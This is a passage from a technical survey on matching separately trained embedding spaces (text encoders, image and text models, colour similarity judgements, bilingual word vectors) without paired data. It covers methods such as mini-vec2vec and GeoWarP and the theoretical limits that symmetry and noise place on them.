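Another test by Schnaus and colleagues suggests why such runs go wrong. They compared starting points for GTR and GTE without refinement. mini-vec2vec's start gave a FOSCTTM of 0.08 with 20 clusters and 0.07 with 30. A better solver for the quadratic assignment problem lowered this to less than 0.001. Evidently, the two spaces contained enough information to match the clusters, and the weaker solver had sometimes missed the best matching. Repeating the clustering also helped, since a single round with the better solver gave an average of 0.10, with large differences between runs.

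Using more encoders can also make the search more reliable. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, embed the items on each side with several encoders and combine the embeddings into one space per side before looking for a rotation. They developed this method for images and captions. It would be harder to apply to a stolen database, where all the source vectors come from one unknown encoder, so only the target side can use several.

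### What the success of a rotation implies

A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, while 25,900 vectors of that length contain about 20 million numbers. This helps explain why mini-vec2vec needs so little data. A rotation cannot change the similarities within a space, so the method's success also means that these encoders largely place the same texts close together. If one encoder had grouped passages by topic and another by writing style, no rotation would have brought matching passages together.

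The translated vectors only roughly match their true targets. After refinement, the average cosine between them was between 0.49 and 0.71, measured with the average vector removed, which corresponds to angles of roughly 60 to 45 degrees. A translated vector can still identify the right text among thousands of candidates because the vectors of the other texts are usually much further away. For comparison, two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

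More flexible maps can reduce this error and still be worse at finding the right text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used known pairs to fit three kinds of map between language models, each trained on a different language. A rotation raised the share of sentences matched correctly from 0.2% to 88.7%. The other two maps, an unrestricted linear map with a shift and a small neural network, had lower squared errors (0.44 and 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the rotation) but matched fewer sentences correctly. This is probably because they stretch some directions more than others, which brings translated embeddings closer to their targets on average but distorts the angles between embeddings.

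Balestriero and LeCun offer an explanation for why the embeddings of separately trained models might differ by little more than a rotation. Their theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar embeddings to two inputs that count as views of the same thing, while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. When two such models observe the same world and training treats the same things as related, both solve the same minimisation problem in different coordinates. If the solution is unique apart from rotation, the two sets of embeddings can differ only by a rotation. If training relates somewhat different things in the two models, the remaining mismatch has an upper limit that grows with that difference.

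The theorem assumes perfect training and inputs that fully determine what they describe. Its uniqueness result also requires whitened embeddings, which ordinary text encoders don't produce, as shown by the large average vector that Dar had to remove. The theorem is therefore only a suggestive explanation for text encoders. It does imply that the choice of which texts to treat as related matters more than the architecture, which is consistent with Jha and colleagues limiting their hypothesis to encoders with the same objective.

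Some newer encoders, known as Matryoshka models, may be easier to align because their coordinates have a partly fixed order. Gemini Embedding 2 is one example. Maystre and colleagues fitted rotations between text encoders using 10,000 paired documents. Between two Matryoshka models, the best rotation typically matched the first 16 to 32 coordinates of one with the leading coordinates of the other. An unpaired search could start from that correspondence, though neither vec2vec nor mini-vec2vec uses it.

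## Can separately trained image and text models be matched without pairs?

Separately trained image and text models can be matched without pairs, but only roughly. GeoWarP, the strongest method so far, tends to place a photograph near captions of similar scenes without being trained on any captioned images. On average, though, hundreds or thousands of wrong captions lie closer to the photograph than the correct one. The result depends heavily on which two models are matched, because some pairs of image and text encoders arrange their subjects much more similarly than others.

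### First attempts

Jha and colleagues came closer to matching text with images when they used vec2vec to translate between ordinary text encoders and CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned images. The table gives top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates.

| Text encoder | Into CLIP's space | Out of CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
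| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some of the failures may be due to bad training runs, which are common with vec2vec. Jha and colleagues also tested only embeddings of texts, not of pictures.

In 2025, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers matched real images to text, but only as class averages. For CIFAR-10, they averaged the image embeddings in each of the ten categories, did the same for text about each category, and looked for the pairing of the two sets of ten points that best preserved the distances within each set. The method requires images already sorted into categories. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37%, compared with 10% for guessing.

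### How GeoWarP works

GeoWarP, which Schnaus and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no categories. It takes a set of image embeddings and a set of text embeddings, each centred and scaled to length 1, and returns a rotation, or a semi-orthogonal map if the dimensions differ.

1. Draw 10,000 embeddings from each set and divide each sample into 30 clusters with k-means.
2. Pair the 30 image centres with the 30 text centres in the way that gives the highest CKA. The true pairing is unknown, but the algorithm can compute CKA for any pairing it proposes.
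3. Repeat both steps 30 times with new samples, which gives 900 matched pairs of centres.
4. Score images against texts by how similarly they relate to those centres.
5. Use the scores to assign texts to images one to one, in blocks of 10,000, and fit a Procrustes map to these provisional pairs.
6. Refine the map 100 times. Each round draws 10,000 new embeddings from each set, translates the images, assigns each to a text, and fits the map again. This is the alternating procedure of Wasserstein Procrustes, which Grave and colleagues used for words.

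The score in step 4 for an image x and a text y is

score(x, y) = (1/900) Σ (x·a)(y·b)

where the sum runs over all matched centres a (image) and b (text). Suppose one matched pair covers kitchens. A photograph of a kettle has a similarity of 0.7 to the image centre. A caption about tea with a similarity of 0.6 to the text centre gains 0.42 from this pair, while a caption about surfing with a similarity of −0.2 loses 0.14.

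Steps 1 to 3 follow mini-vec2vec, with a better solver for the matching problem. Those steps were enough between text encoders, where refinement added nothing measurable, but refinement matters between images and text. Schnaus and colleagues tested each stage on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions, and the language model Qwen3-8B. FOSCTTM fell from 0.076 after step 5 to 0.020 after step 6. Starting instead from sorted similarities, as VecMap does for words, gave 0.47 before refinement, close to the chance level of 0.5.

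### How close the matches are

The main experiment combined seven image encoders with three language models, making 21 model pairs. Schnaus and colleagues fitted maps on four collections of captioned images. One, MS COCO, has everyday photographs with short captions, and the other three have long, detailed descriptions. They took images from one half of each collection and captions from the other half, so no image's own caption was in the data. They then tested every map on another 40,504 captioned COCO photographs. The table gives averages over the 21 model pairs, except for CLIP.

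| Method and data | FOSCTTM | Wrong captions closer than the right one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 0.0006 | about 24 |
| GeoWarP, images and captions from COCO | 0.154 | about 6,200 |
| mini-vec2vec, images and captions from COCO | 0.223 | about 9,000 |
| GeoWarP, images and captions from different collections | 0.236 | about 9,600 |
| Chance | 0.5 | about 20,250 |

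A score of 0.154 means that the right caption for a photograph ranks about 6,200th out of 40,504 on average. That is good enough to rule out most unrelated captions but far from identifying the right one. Results varied widely between model pairs, and for DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B the right caption ranked about 800th. GeoWarP beat mini-vec2vec for 17 of the 21 model pairs, and vec2vec was generally close to chance.

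Broad categories are easier to match. One can classify an image by translating its embedding and picking the nearest category name. GeoWarP's maps averaged 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although they had been fitted only on COCO. On the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the five nearest names included the right one 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

Schnaus and colleagues also used the maps to generate pictures. They trained an image generator on ImageNet pictures alone, then gave it translated captions. The pictures often had the right kind of scene but lacked details. They scored the pictures automatically, using questions based on each caption and checking the answers against the picture. The answers were right 55% of the time for the map learned without pairs, compared with 27% for a random map and 82% for a system trained on tens of millions of captioned images.

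In the test with different collections, the photographs came from COCO and the captions were paragraph-long descriptions of other images. GeoWarP had no hidden pairing to recover, yet most pairs of models still matched about as well as before. Most of the loss came from the way Schnaus and colleagues embedded text with Qwen3-8B. They prompted the model to imagine the scene in a caption and averaged its internal states as it wrote. This seems to add visual detail that short captions leave out, but it made matching worse with long ones. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen3 model, the method raised CKA with the images by 0.09 for single-sentence captions and lowered it by 0.11 for full descriptions. The quality of a match therefore depends on how the embedding is extracted as well as on the model.

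### What a few pairs add

Captioned photographs are easy to find, so Vulić and colleagues' objection to doing without dictionaries also applies to doing without image-text pairs. GeoWarP can use whatever pairs exist. It treats them as fixed matches when pairing the cluster centres, and together gives them as much weight as the provisional pairs when fitting the map.

Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven methods that need pairs, including ASIF and a plain Procrustes map, on DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than the best of the other methods. The advantage shrank to 5.4 times at 50 pairs and 3.2 times at 100, and a Procrustes map nearly matched GeoWarP at 1,000. The other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to equal the result GeoWarP achieved without any, except for one that never equaled it.

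These figures come from a single pair of models that match unusually well, with an error of about 0.02 before any pairs are added. GeoWarP may save fewer pairs when it starts from a poor match. Still, the experiment suggests that structure and examples work best together, as with self-learning from a small dictionary.

### Which spaces can be matched

GeoWarP works best when the two spaces have a high CKA. Across all the image and language models and the four collections, CKA explained 73% of the variance in FOSCTTM, while agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours explained 40%.

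Schnaus and colleagues then tried 14 kinds of paired data, mostly from the sciences, and CKA explained 69% of the variance. The table shows nine of the 14 kinds.

| Spaces | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of the forces between atoms | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
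| Gene activity and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene activity in human and mouse cells | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Galaxy images and galaxy spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Low CKA predicts failure more reliably than high CKA predicts success. Matching was close to chance for all six kinds of data with a CKA of 0.25 or less. But brain scans and tissue images had very different errors even though both have a CKA of 0.62, and results for the pair with the highest CKA varied widely between runs. Calculating CKA also requires known pairs, so it can help explain a result afterwards, but someone with two unpaired sets can't use it to predict whether matching will work.

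### Coarse structure or local neighbourhoods?

Researchers disagree about what image and text models have in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that they share only local structure. After correction for chance, agreement about which items are neighbours still grew with model size, but the distances between neighbours did not converge, and neither did other measures of similarity. Raw similarity scores need this correction because they are inflated for large models. CKA is above zero even for unrelated spaces, especially when embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Many studies also report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. The correction involves shuffling the pairing many times, computing the same score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled results.

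*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Agreement about a fixed number of nearest neighbours collapsed when the test set grew to millions of items, but it was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 photographs, but the closest 0.001% of a million. Two models may both place a photograph of a kitchen near other kitchens but differ in which ten are closest.

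Schnaus and colleagues also found that, when compared under equal conditions, cluster centres agreed much better across image and text spaces than items within a cluster did. By most measures, the ten directions in which the embeddings vary most accounted for nearly all the agreement.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of the conflict to the measures. Correcting for the choice of the best layer can remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction made CKA fall with model size, although CKA at a fixed layer rose. Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse on large test sets to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance when there are more items. You and colleagues had reported global agreement by comparing the links in a tree connecting all items, but the links that agreed turned out to be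 mostly between nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether the overall shapes converge as models grow.

Much of this dispute is about whether agreement increases with model size. GeoWarP needs only enough agreement between the two models being matched. Its results favour the view that models agree mainly on coarse structure, since it succeeds by matching 30 large clusters and then has difficulty identifying individual items.

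Comparing embeddings also does not show how a model uses them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how internal representations propagate through a network to its output, and reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in this respect too. Some of the models it compares, such as Qwen3-VL, were trained on paired images and text.

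### Training models so that they match

The theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, which says that under ideal conditions joint-embedding models differ only by a rotation if training treats the same things as related, also covers an image encoder and a text encoder. What matters is each encoder's positive pairs, the inputs that its training counts as views of related scenes. If the two encoders' positive pairs relate scenes differently, the root-mean-square distance between matching embeddings after the best rotation is at most

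(2√2/δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are tables of how often each encoder's training relates any two scenes, adjusted for how common the scenes are. The gap δ measures how clearly the directions an encoder keeps stand out from those it drops.

In practice, a caption also has features that no photograph shares, such as its wording. If two masked copies of one caption form a positive pair, the encoder learns the wording they share. Two people's captions of the same photograph share mainly the scene, and Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "good views". They argue that predicting the next word resembles training on masked copies, because the start of a text and its continuation share a style.

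To test this, they trained three 109-million-parameter text encoders on the same texts from 940 million web images, then used GeoWarP unchanged to match each one to DINOv2 on COCO. The table shows top-1 accuracy for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories, it shows how often the right name was among the nearest five.

| Text encoder | FOSCTTM | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
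| Trained on different texts about one image | 0.018 | 86% | 64% |
| Trained on masked copies of one text | 0.026 | 78% | 47% |
| Trained to predict the next word | 0.287 | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83% | 48% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84% | 69% |

Half the runs with the next-word encoder failed. The encoder trained on masked copies did nearly as well as the one trained on different texts on FOSCTTM, an error measure, so the choice of views mattered less for coarse matching on COCO than the theory suggests. Qwen3-8B had an equally low error despite being a next-word model, though it is about 70 times larger. Training on different texts had a clearer advantage on Flickr photographs, where only about 15,000 images and 15,000 captions were available for fitting. The encoder trained this way ranked the right caption first among 1,000 for 16% of Flickr images, while none of the other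 text encoders tested exceeded 0.3%.

No experiment met the theorem's conditions exactly, and DINOv2 learns from crops of the same photograph. GeoWarP received no image-text pairs, but its best text encoder had benefited from them indirectly. The encoder's training texts were grouped by the image they described, and an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each image. That model processes images with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. In a smaller test, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the model's captions with paraphrases written from text alone, and the share of ten nearest neighbours in common with DINOv2 fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

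## When does structure alone fail to single out the right translation?

Structure alone fails when the items in a space can trade places without changing the distances between them. A wrong translation then fits exactly as well as the right one, so no method that compares only the shapes of the two spaces can identify the right one. Few real spaces have exact symmetries like this, but many have near-symmetries, in which a swap changes the distances only slightly. Small differences between the two models can then make the swapped translation fit better than the correct one.

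### Four concepts, four perfect translations

A symmetry of a concept space is a relabelling σ of its concepts that keeps every distance the same:

d(σ(i), σ(j)) = d(i, j) for all concepts i and j

Leaving every label alone always counts as one. Take four concepts at the corners of a rectangle: A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (3, 1) and D (0, 1). The long sides have length 3, the short sides 1 and the diagonals about 3.16. A second model has the same rectangle in some other orientation, without labels. Of the 24 ways to match the corners, four preserve all six distances:

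- the correct matching
- A swapped with B, and C with D
- A swapped with D, and B with C
- A swapped with C, and B with D

The same thing happens in any symmetric space. Let π be the right matching and d′ the distance in the second space, so that d′(π(i), π(j)) = d(i, j). Relabelling the concepts with σ before matching them gives

d′(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j))) = d(σ(i), σ(j)) = d(i, j)

so the relabelled matching also fits perfectly, and a space with k symmetries has k perfect matchings. Searching for a rotation or reflection instead of a matching doesn't help, because each of the three swaps is itself a rotation or reflection of the rectangle onto itself. Cycle consistency doesn't help either, since the return trip undoes the swap.

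One known pair is enough to settle this example, because only the correct matching preserves the distances and leaves A in place. A fifth concept can also settle it without a known pair. At (1, 0), its distances to A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 2.24 and 1.41, and only one matching preserves all ten distances. But a fifth concept at the centre of the rectangle would not rule out any of the matchings, because it would be 1.58 from every corner.

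### Near-symmetry and noise

If D moves to (0, 1.2) in both spaces, only the correct matching still fits perfectly, but three others come close. Swapping A with B and C with D gives a summed squared mismatch of about 0.09 over the six distances. Swapping A with C and B with D gives 0.08, and swapping A with D and B with C gives 0.01. Swapping only A and B gives 17.6.

Suppose the second model is slightly off and has C at (3, 1.15) and D at (0, 1.05). Each error is 0.15, or 5% of the rectangle's long side. The correct matching now has a mismatch of 0.050, while swapping A with B and C with D gives a mismatch of 0.006. An algorithm that checked all 24 matchings would therefore return the swap.

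More data fixes this if the errors are random, because averaging more measurements of the same concepts shrinks them. It does not help if the second model really does place C and D differently, because the wrong matching would still fit best however accurate the measurements were.

### Searches that stop too early

Sometimes the right matching fits best, but the algorithm never finds it. Ninety-three items allow about 10¹⁴⁴ matchings, too many to check, so practical methods may get stuck on a worse one. This sometimes happened to the cluster matching in mini-vec2vec on GTR and GTE, until Schnaus and colleagues used a better solver. Restarting the search also helps, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that spaces with less symmetry can be aligned better.

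On a benchmark with known pairs, one can tell a failed search from bad data by scoring the true matching with the algorithm's own objective. If the true matching scores better than the algorithm's answer, the search failed. If it scores worse, a better search would not help.

| Cause of the wrong match | More data on the same items | More items | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | No help | Helps if the new items break the symmetry | No help |
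| Near-symmetry hidden by noise | Helps if the errors are random | Usually helps | No help |
| Search stuck in a local optimum | Little help | May help or hurt | Helps |

### Do systems of concepts have unique structures?

Cognitive scientists faced this problem before anyone translated text embeddings. Some philosophers hold that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two people never have quite the same set of concepts, so on this view they could never share a concept. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) replied that two people's concepts only need to correspond. They wrote an algorithm, ABSURDIST, that finds these correspondences from the distances between concepts within each system.

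ABSURDIST keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair of concepts, one from each system. All scores start near 0.5. In each round, the score for matching concept q in one system with concept x in the other rises if q's distances to other concepts resemble x's distances to those concepts' likely partners. It falls if q or x also scores highly with other concepts. After 4,000 rounds, any pair scoring above 0.55 counts as a correspondence.

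Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random on a plane, made a slightly noisy copy, and ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of noise and number of points. With 0.3% noise, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half the runs with three points, 74% with five and 92% with fifteen, because adding points gave each one a more distinctive set of distances. With 0.6% noise, adding points no longer helped. The rate was 23% with three points and 17% with fifteen, though random guessing would almost never match all fifteen. Most runs were either completely right or completely wrong. In many of the failures no pair passed the threshold, so the algorithm returned no answer, which is safer than returning a wrong match.

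Two concepts can have the same set of distances to the others without being interchangeable. In one test of ABSURDIST, points A and E in a system of five had the same four distances to the other points (187, 278, 333 and 400), but in a different order. VecMap's first step compares sorted lists of similarities, so it could not tell such points apart. ABSURDIST always told them apart, because it also uses the distances among the other three points. An exact symmetry must preserve the whole table of distances, which is a much stronger condition than two rows containing the same values.

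With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST found 31% of the correspondences without outside information. A hint about one true pair would have raised this to at most 35.6% if it had fixed only that pair. The actual gain was much larger, because each correct match helps to settle others.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) studied real concepts, training separate embeddings on text, photographs and sound recordings. Text and images shared 434 concepts, text and audio 332, and images and audio 71. They scored a proposed matching by the rank correlation between the two tables of similarities, then sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy. More accurate matchings generally scored higher, and this relationship strengthened with the number of concepts. Between text and images, the correlation between accuracy and score was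 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

Roads and Love call a wrong matching "misleading" if it scores higher than the right one. They illustrate this with an imagined text embedding in which "fox" and "rabbit" have traded places, so the best-scoring matching links the word "fox" to pictures of rabbits. Their measure of alignment strength is 1 if no wrong matching is misleading and 0 if all are. For 10 concepts, it was 0.50 with text and images and 0.61 when they added audio. For 59 concepts, it was about 0.95 either way. Choosing words that children learn early also raised the strength in small systems, from 0.53 to 0.65 for the smallest sets.

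These figures come from random samples of matchings, not from a search for the best one. Even if 95% of wrong matchings score below the truth, an optimiser that finds the highest score will return a wrong matching if just one scores above it. The wrong matchings that outscore the truth are probably near misses. Among birds, fruits and musical instruments, swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, while swapping concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%. A little noise can therefore make two fruits indistinguishable while fruits and instruments can still be told apart.

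*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* found the same pattern when it compared how people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words. The two sets of similarities agreed on broad categories but did not match individual items one to one.

### Colour similarity in people and language models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different pairs of colours looked, drawing the pairs from 93 colours. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled ratings into groups of 128 people. They then matched one group's colours to another's with the Gromov-Wasserstein objective, which compares only distances within each group. They repeated this for 20 random choices of groups, running the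 search 200 times for each and keeping the best fit.

Between two groups with typical vision, the matching ranked the same colour first 51% of the time and in the top five 94% of the time. Between two colour-blind groups, the figures were 57% and 95%. Between a typical group and a colour-blind group, they fell to 3.8% and 11.7%, close to the chance levels of 1.1% and 5.4%.

In the example that Kawakita and colleagues show in detail, the best-fitting solutions were wrong, so the matching probably didn't fail because the search got stuck. Greenish and reddish colours lie close together in the colour-blind group's space and far apart in the other group's, which probably shifted enough distances to favour a wrong matching. More ratings would not remove this difference. The two groups' distance tables still had a correlation of 0.66, so a fairly high correlation when the pairs are known does not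 guarantee that an algorithm could find those pairs.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used the same human ratings to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models the colours' hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, asked for the same kind of ratings, and averaged five trials. For comparison, they calculated distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard systems of colour coordinates. The table compares each model and coordinate system with people who have typical colour vision.

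| Compared with typical vision | Rank correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but almost none of its colours were matched correctly, and the wrong matches were not even to similar colours. GPT-3.5's low score makes it look worse than it is, because its wrong matches were mostly to similar colours.

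GPT-4 matched people better than two groups of people matched each other, probably in part because the GPT-4 comparison averaged over all 426 participants instead of 128, which left less noise in the human distances. Kawakita and colleagues (2025) estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

### The inverted spectrum

In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa, although both call tomatoes red and grass green. If this swap were an exact symmetry of colour experience, the two people would always give identical ratings of how similar colours are, and comparing the structure of their ratings could not detect the swap.

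Hue seems to have such symmetries. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, model hue as a circle, and a perfectly even circle looks the same after any turn or flip. But they also note that real perceptual spaces are markedly asymmetric, and the successful matching of typical groups supports this. If swapping red with green left the distances among the 93 colours almost unchanged, the best-fitting solutions should often have made that swap, but their matches were rarely far from the right colours. Group averages could still hide a few individuals with inverted experience.

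A structural match is also weaker evidence than it may seem that two people experience colours alike. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Allen argues that two people could have the same structure of colour experience while every colour looks different to them. Kawakita and colleagues accept that a structural match is necessary but not sufficient for shared experience. They point out that GPT-4's ratings match human ones, but they do not conclude from this that it has human colour experiences.

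Identical structure also does not guarantee identical meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky recall Hilary Putnam's imaginary twin earth, where the liquid that people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. The concepts on each planet could be related to one another in identical ways, and a structural method would then correctly match "water" with "water" even though the two words refer to different substances.

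### How much noise can a method tolerate?

Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, studied a simplified version of the problem that allows exact theorems. They draw n vectors x at random from a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, then shuffle them, apply an unknown rotation or reflection Q, and add noise:

yᵢ = Qx_π(i) + σzᵢ

Here π is the hidden matching, z is Gaussian noise and σ is its size. At σ = 1, the noise is as large as the signal. Recovering Q and π from the two clouds is called the Procrustes-Wasserstein problem. When recovery is possible depends on how d compares with log n, because many points in few dimensions crowd together. The table includes two conditions from earlier work, for getting every match or almost every match right in low dimensions.

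| Number of dimensions | What one wants to recover | σ must be far below |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than log n | Every match | n^(−2/d) |
| Far fewer than log n | Almost every match | n^(−1/d) |
| Far fewer than log n | The rotation, and matches close to the true ones | d^(−1/2) |
| Far more than log n | The rotation, and almost every match | 1 |

With 1,000 items in three dimensions, the first three limits are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.58. Near misses remain possible at much higher noise than exact matches do. When there are few dimensions, adding items also makes exact matching harder, because each item gains closer neighbours that it can be confused with. This may be why fifteen points lost their advantage over three in Goldstone and Rogosky's noisier test.

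Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, while the natural logarithm of a million is only 14, so they belong in the last row. There, for d ≥ 2 log n and large enough n, Even and colleagues prove that the best-fitting solution almost certainly gets at least this share of matches right:

1 − max(60σ², c₁d/n, c₂ log n / (d log d))

where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants. If the last two terms are negligible, σ = 0.05 guarantees 85% correct matches, but σ = 0.13 guarantees nothing. That is a very strict limit, since σ = 0.13 still means a cosine of about 0.99 between a correctly rotated vector and its target. The cosines of 0.49 to 0.71 that Dar measured after translating text embeddings would correspond to σ between 1 and 1.8, yet those translations nearly always identified the right text. The bound is probably loose, and real embeddings also form clusters, which give a method much more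 to work with than a round cloud.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the rotation Q. When Q is known, earlier work cited by Even and colleagues shows that every item can be matched in high dimensions as long as the noise level σ is below about ½√(d/log n). For 8,192 items in 768 dimensions, that limit is about 4.6, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.21. Real embeddings tolerate less noise because they use some directions much more than others, but the result helps explain how such rough translations can still pick out the right text.

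The theorems for an unknown rotation also assume unlimited computing time. Even and colleagues' practical algorithm, Ping-Pong, is a close variant of Grave and colleagues' Wasserstein Procrustes. They can guarantee its success only when the noise is far smaller than those theorems allow, shrinking as a power of n. In simulations with 100 to 200 points, Ping-Pong mostly did better than Wasserstein Procrustes.

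Recovering the rotation in this model depends on both clouds containing the same n items. A round Gaussian cloud has no preferred direction, so only the particular points drawn can reveal the rotation. If the two sides held different items, as two collections of private documents would, every rotation would fit equally well, no matter how many items each side had. Grave and colleagues use random batches, and Even and colleagues raise the related worry that two batches much smaller than √n will probably have no items in common. Methods such as mini-vec2vec can work with separate collections only because real texts form clusters of different sizes at uneven distances, which breaks the symmetry.

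## Why does translation fail on rare words, abstract concepts and mismatched corpora?

A model has seen few uses of a rare word, so the word's vector is unreliable. When two corpora cover different subjects, the same word has different neighbours in each. A word with several meanings gets one vector that blends them. Each of these problems makes the two embedding spaces differ in shape. One can test how serious the difference is by fitting a map with known translation pairs. If that map translates well, a good rotation exists and the search without pairs missed it; otherwise, the problem is in the vectors themselves.

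Most of the evidence about words dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns methods that few researchers use now, such as MUSE and VecMap. It is still the most detailed evidence on these causes. A 2025 experiment with whole-text encoders found a similar weakness for unfamiliar subjects.

### Rare words

A word's vector summarises the contexts it occurs in. If each context adds independent noise, the noise in the vector shrinks with the square root of the number of occurrences, so a word 100 times rarer than another has a vector about ten times as noisy. Rare words also have little or no influence on the map, since MUSE and VecMap build their dictionaries from frequent words.

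Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* that standard tests concealed much of this problem. Most words in the MUSE test dictionaries they examined are among the 10,000 most frequent in their language, and the dictionaries list only 3% of the average verb's forms. They therefore built 40 dictionaries that include most inflected forms, for pairs of Slavic languages and pairs of Romance languages. They tested methods that start from known translations.

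Accuracy when translating from Catalan to Portuguese was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. The two languages are closely related, which makes translation easier. From French to Spanish, accuracy was 57% for singular nouns, 51% for infinitives, 35% for verbs in the third-person plural future, and 1.5% for plural commands. Wikipedia contains few commands, and the French forms usually look the same as the ordinary present tense, so ambiguity may explain part of the low accuracy for commands.

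Some of these errors were wrong words and others were wrong forms of the right word. To separate the two, Czarnowska and colleagues let the method choose only among forms of the correct word. Accuracy from French to Spanish rose from 48% to 78%, eliminating more than half of the errors. The remaining errors were mostly in rare forms. When the method could choose from all words, matching only words with the same grammatical form while fitting the map raised accuracy from 48% to 50%.

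A more recent test shows that poor vectors limit translation even with a dictionary. In *Edeflip*, Abioye and Ge (2025) fitted a Procrustes map from English to Yoruba, a West African language, using a dictionary of about 3,700 word pairs. They tested two sets of Yoruba vectors. One came from Wikipedia and covered 21,730 words, but many of those words lacked the accents that distinguish Yoruba words. The other came from cleaner text and covered 113,572 words.

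After centring and normalisation, top-1 accuracy was 12% with the Wikipedia vectors and 19% with the cleaner ones. Without those steps, the cleaner vectors did worse, scoring 7% while the Wikipedia vectors scored 11%. The test had only 161 words, so seven percentage points is about 11 words. But all four scores were low even with thousands of known pairs, so a better unpaired search would not have helped much.

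### Different languages, or too little text?

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested MUSE on languages that its developers had not tried, and looked for a measure that would predict its failures. Their measure compares networks of neighbouring words:

1. Take a sample of words in one language and their translations in the other. Within each language, link the words that are nearest neighbours.
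2. For each network, write down the Laplacian matrix L = D − A. A has a 1 for every linked pair of words and 0 elsewhere. D has each word's number of links on its diagonal.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of L and sort them from largest to smallest. They depend only on the pattern of links, so the order of the words doesn't matter.
4. For each network, count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach 90% of their total. Let k be the smaller of the two counts.
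5. Add up the squared differences between the k largest eigenvalues:

Δ = Σᵢ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)², for i from 1 to k

A Δ of 0 means these eigenvalues agree, and larger values mean the networks differ more. In both Model A and Model B, linking each word to its nearest neighbour gives the chain dog–cat–car, with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, so Δ is 0. If another model linked all three words to one another, its eigenvalues would be 3, 3 and 0, and Δ would be (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. However, a chain with "dog" in the middle would also give a Δ of 0, so words can have different neighbours in two models even when Δ is low.

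The table shows Δ and top-1 accuracy for translation from English. In the last column, the method started from words spelled the same in both languages, such as names, instead of from adversarial training.

| Language | Δ | MUSE without pairs | Start from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 2.56 | 46.8% | 52.6% |
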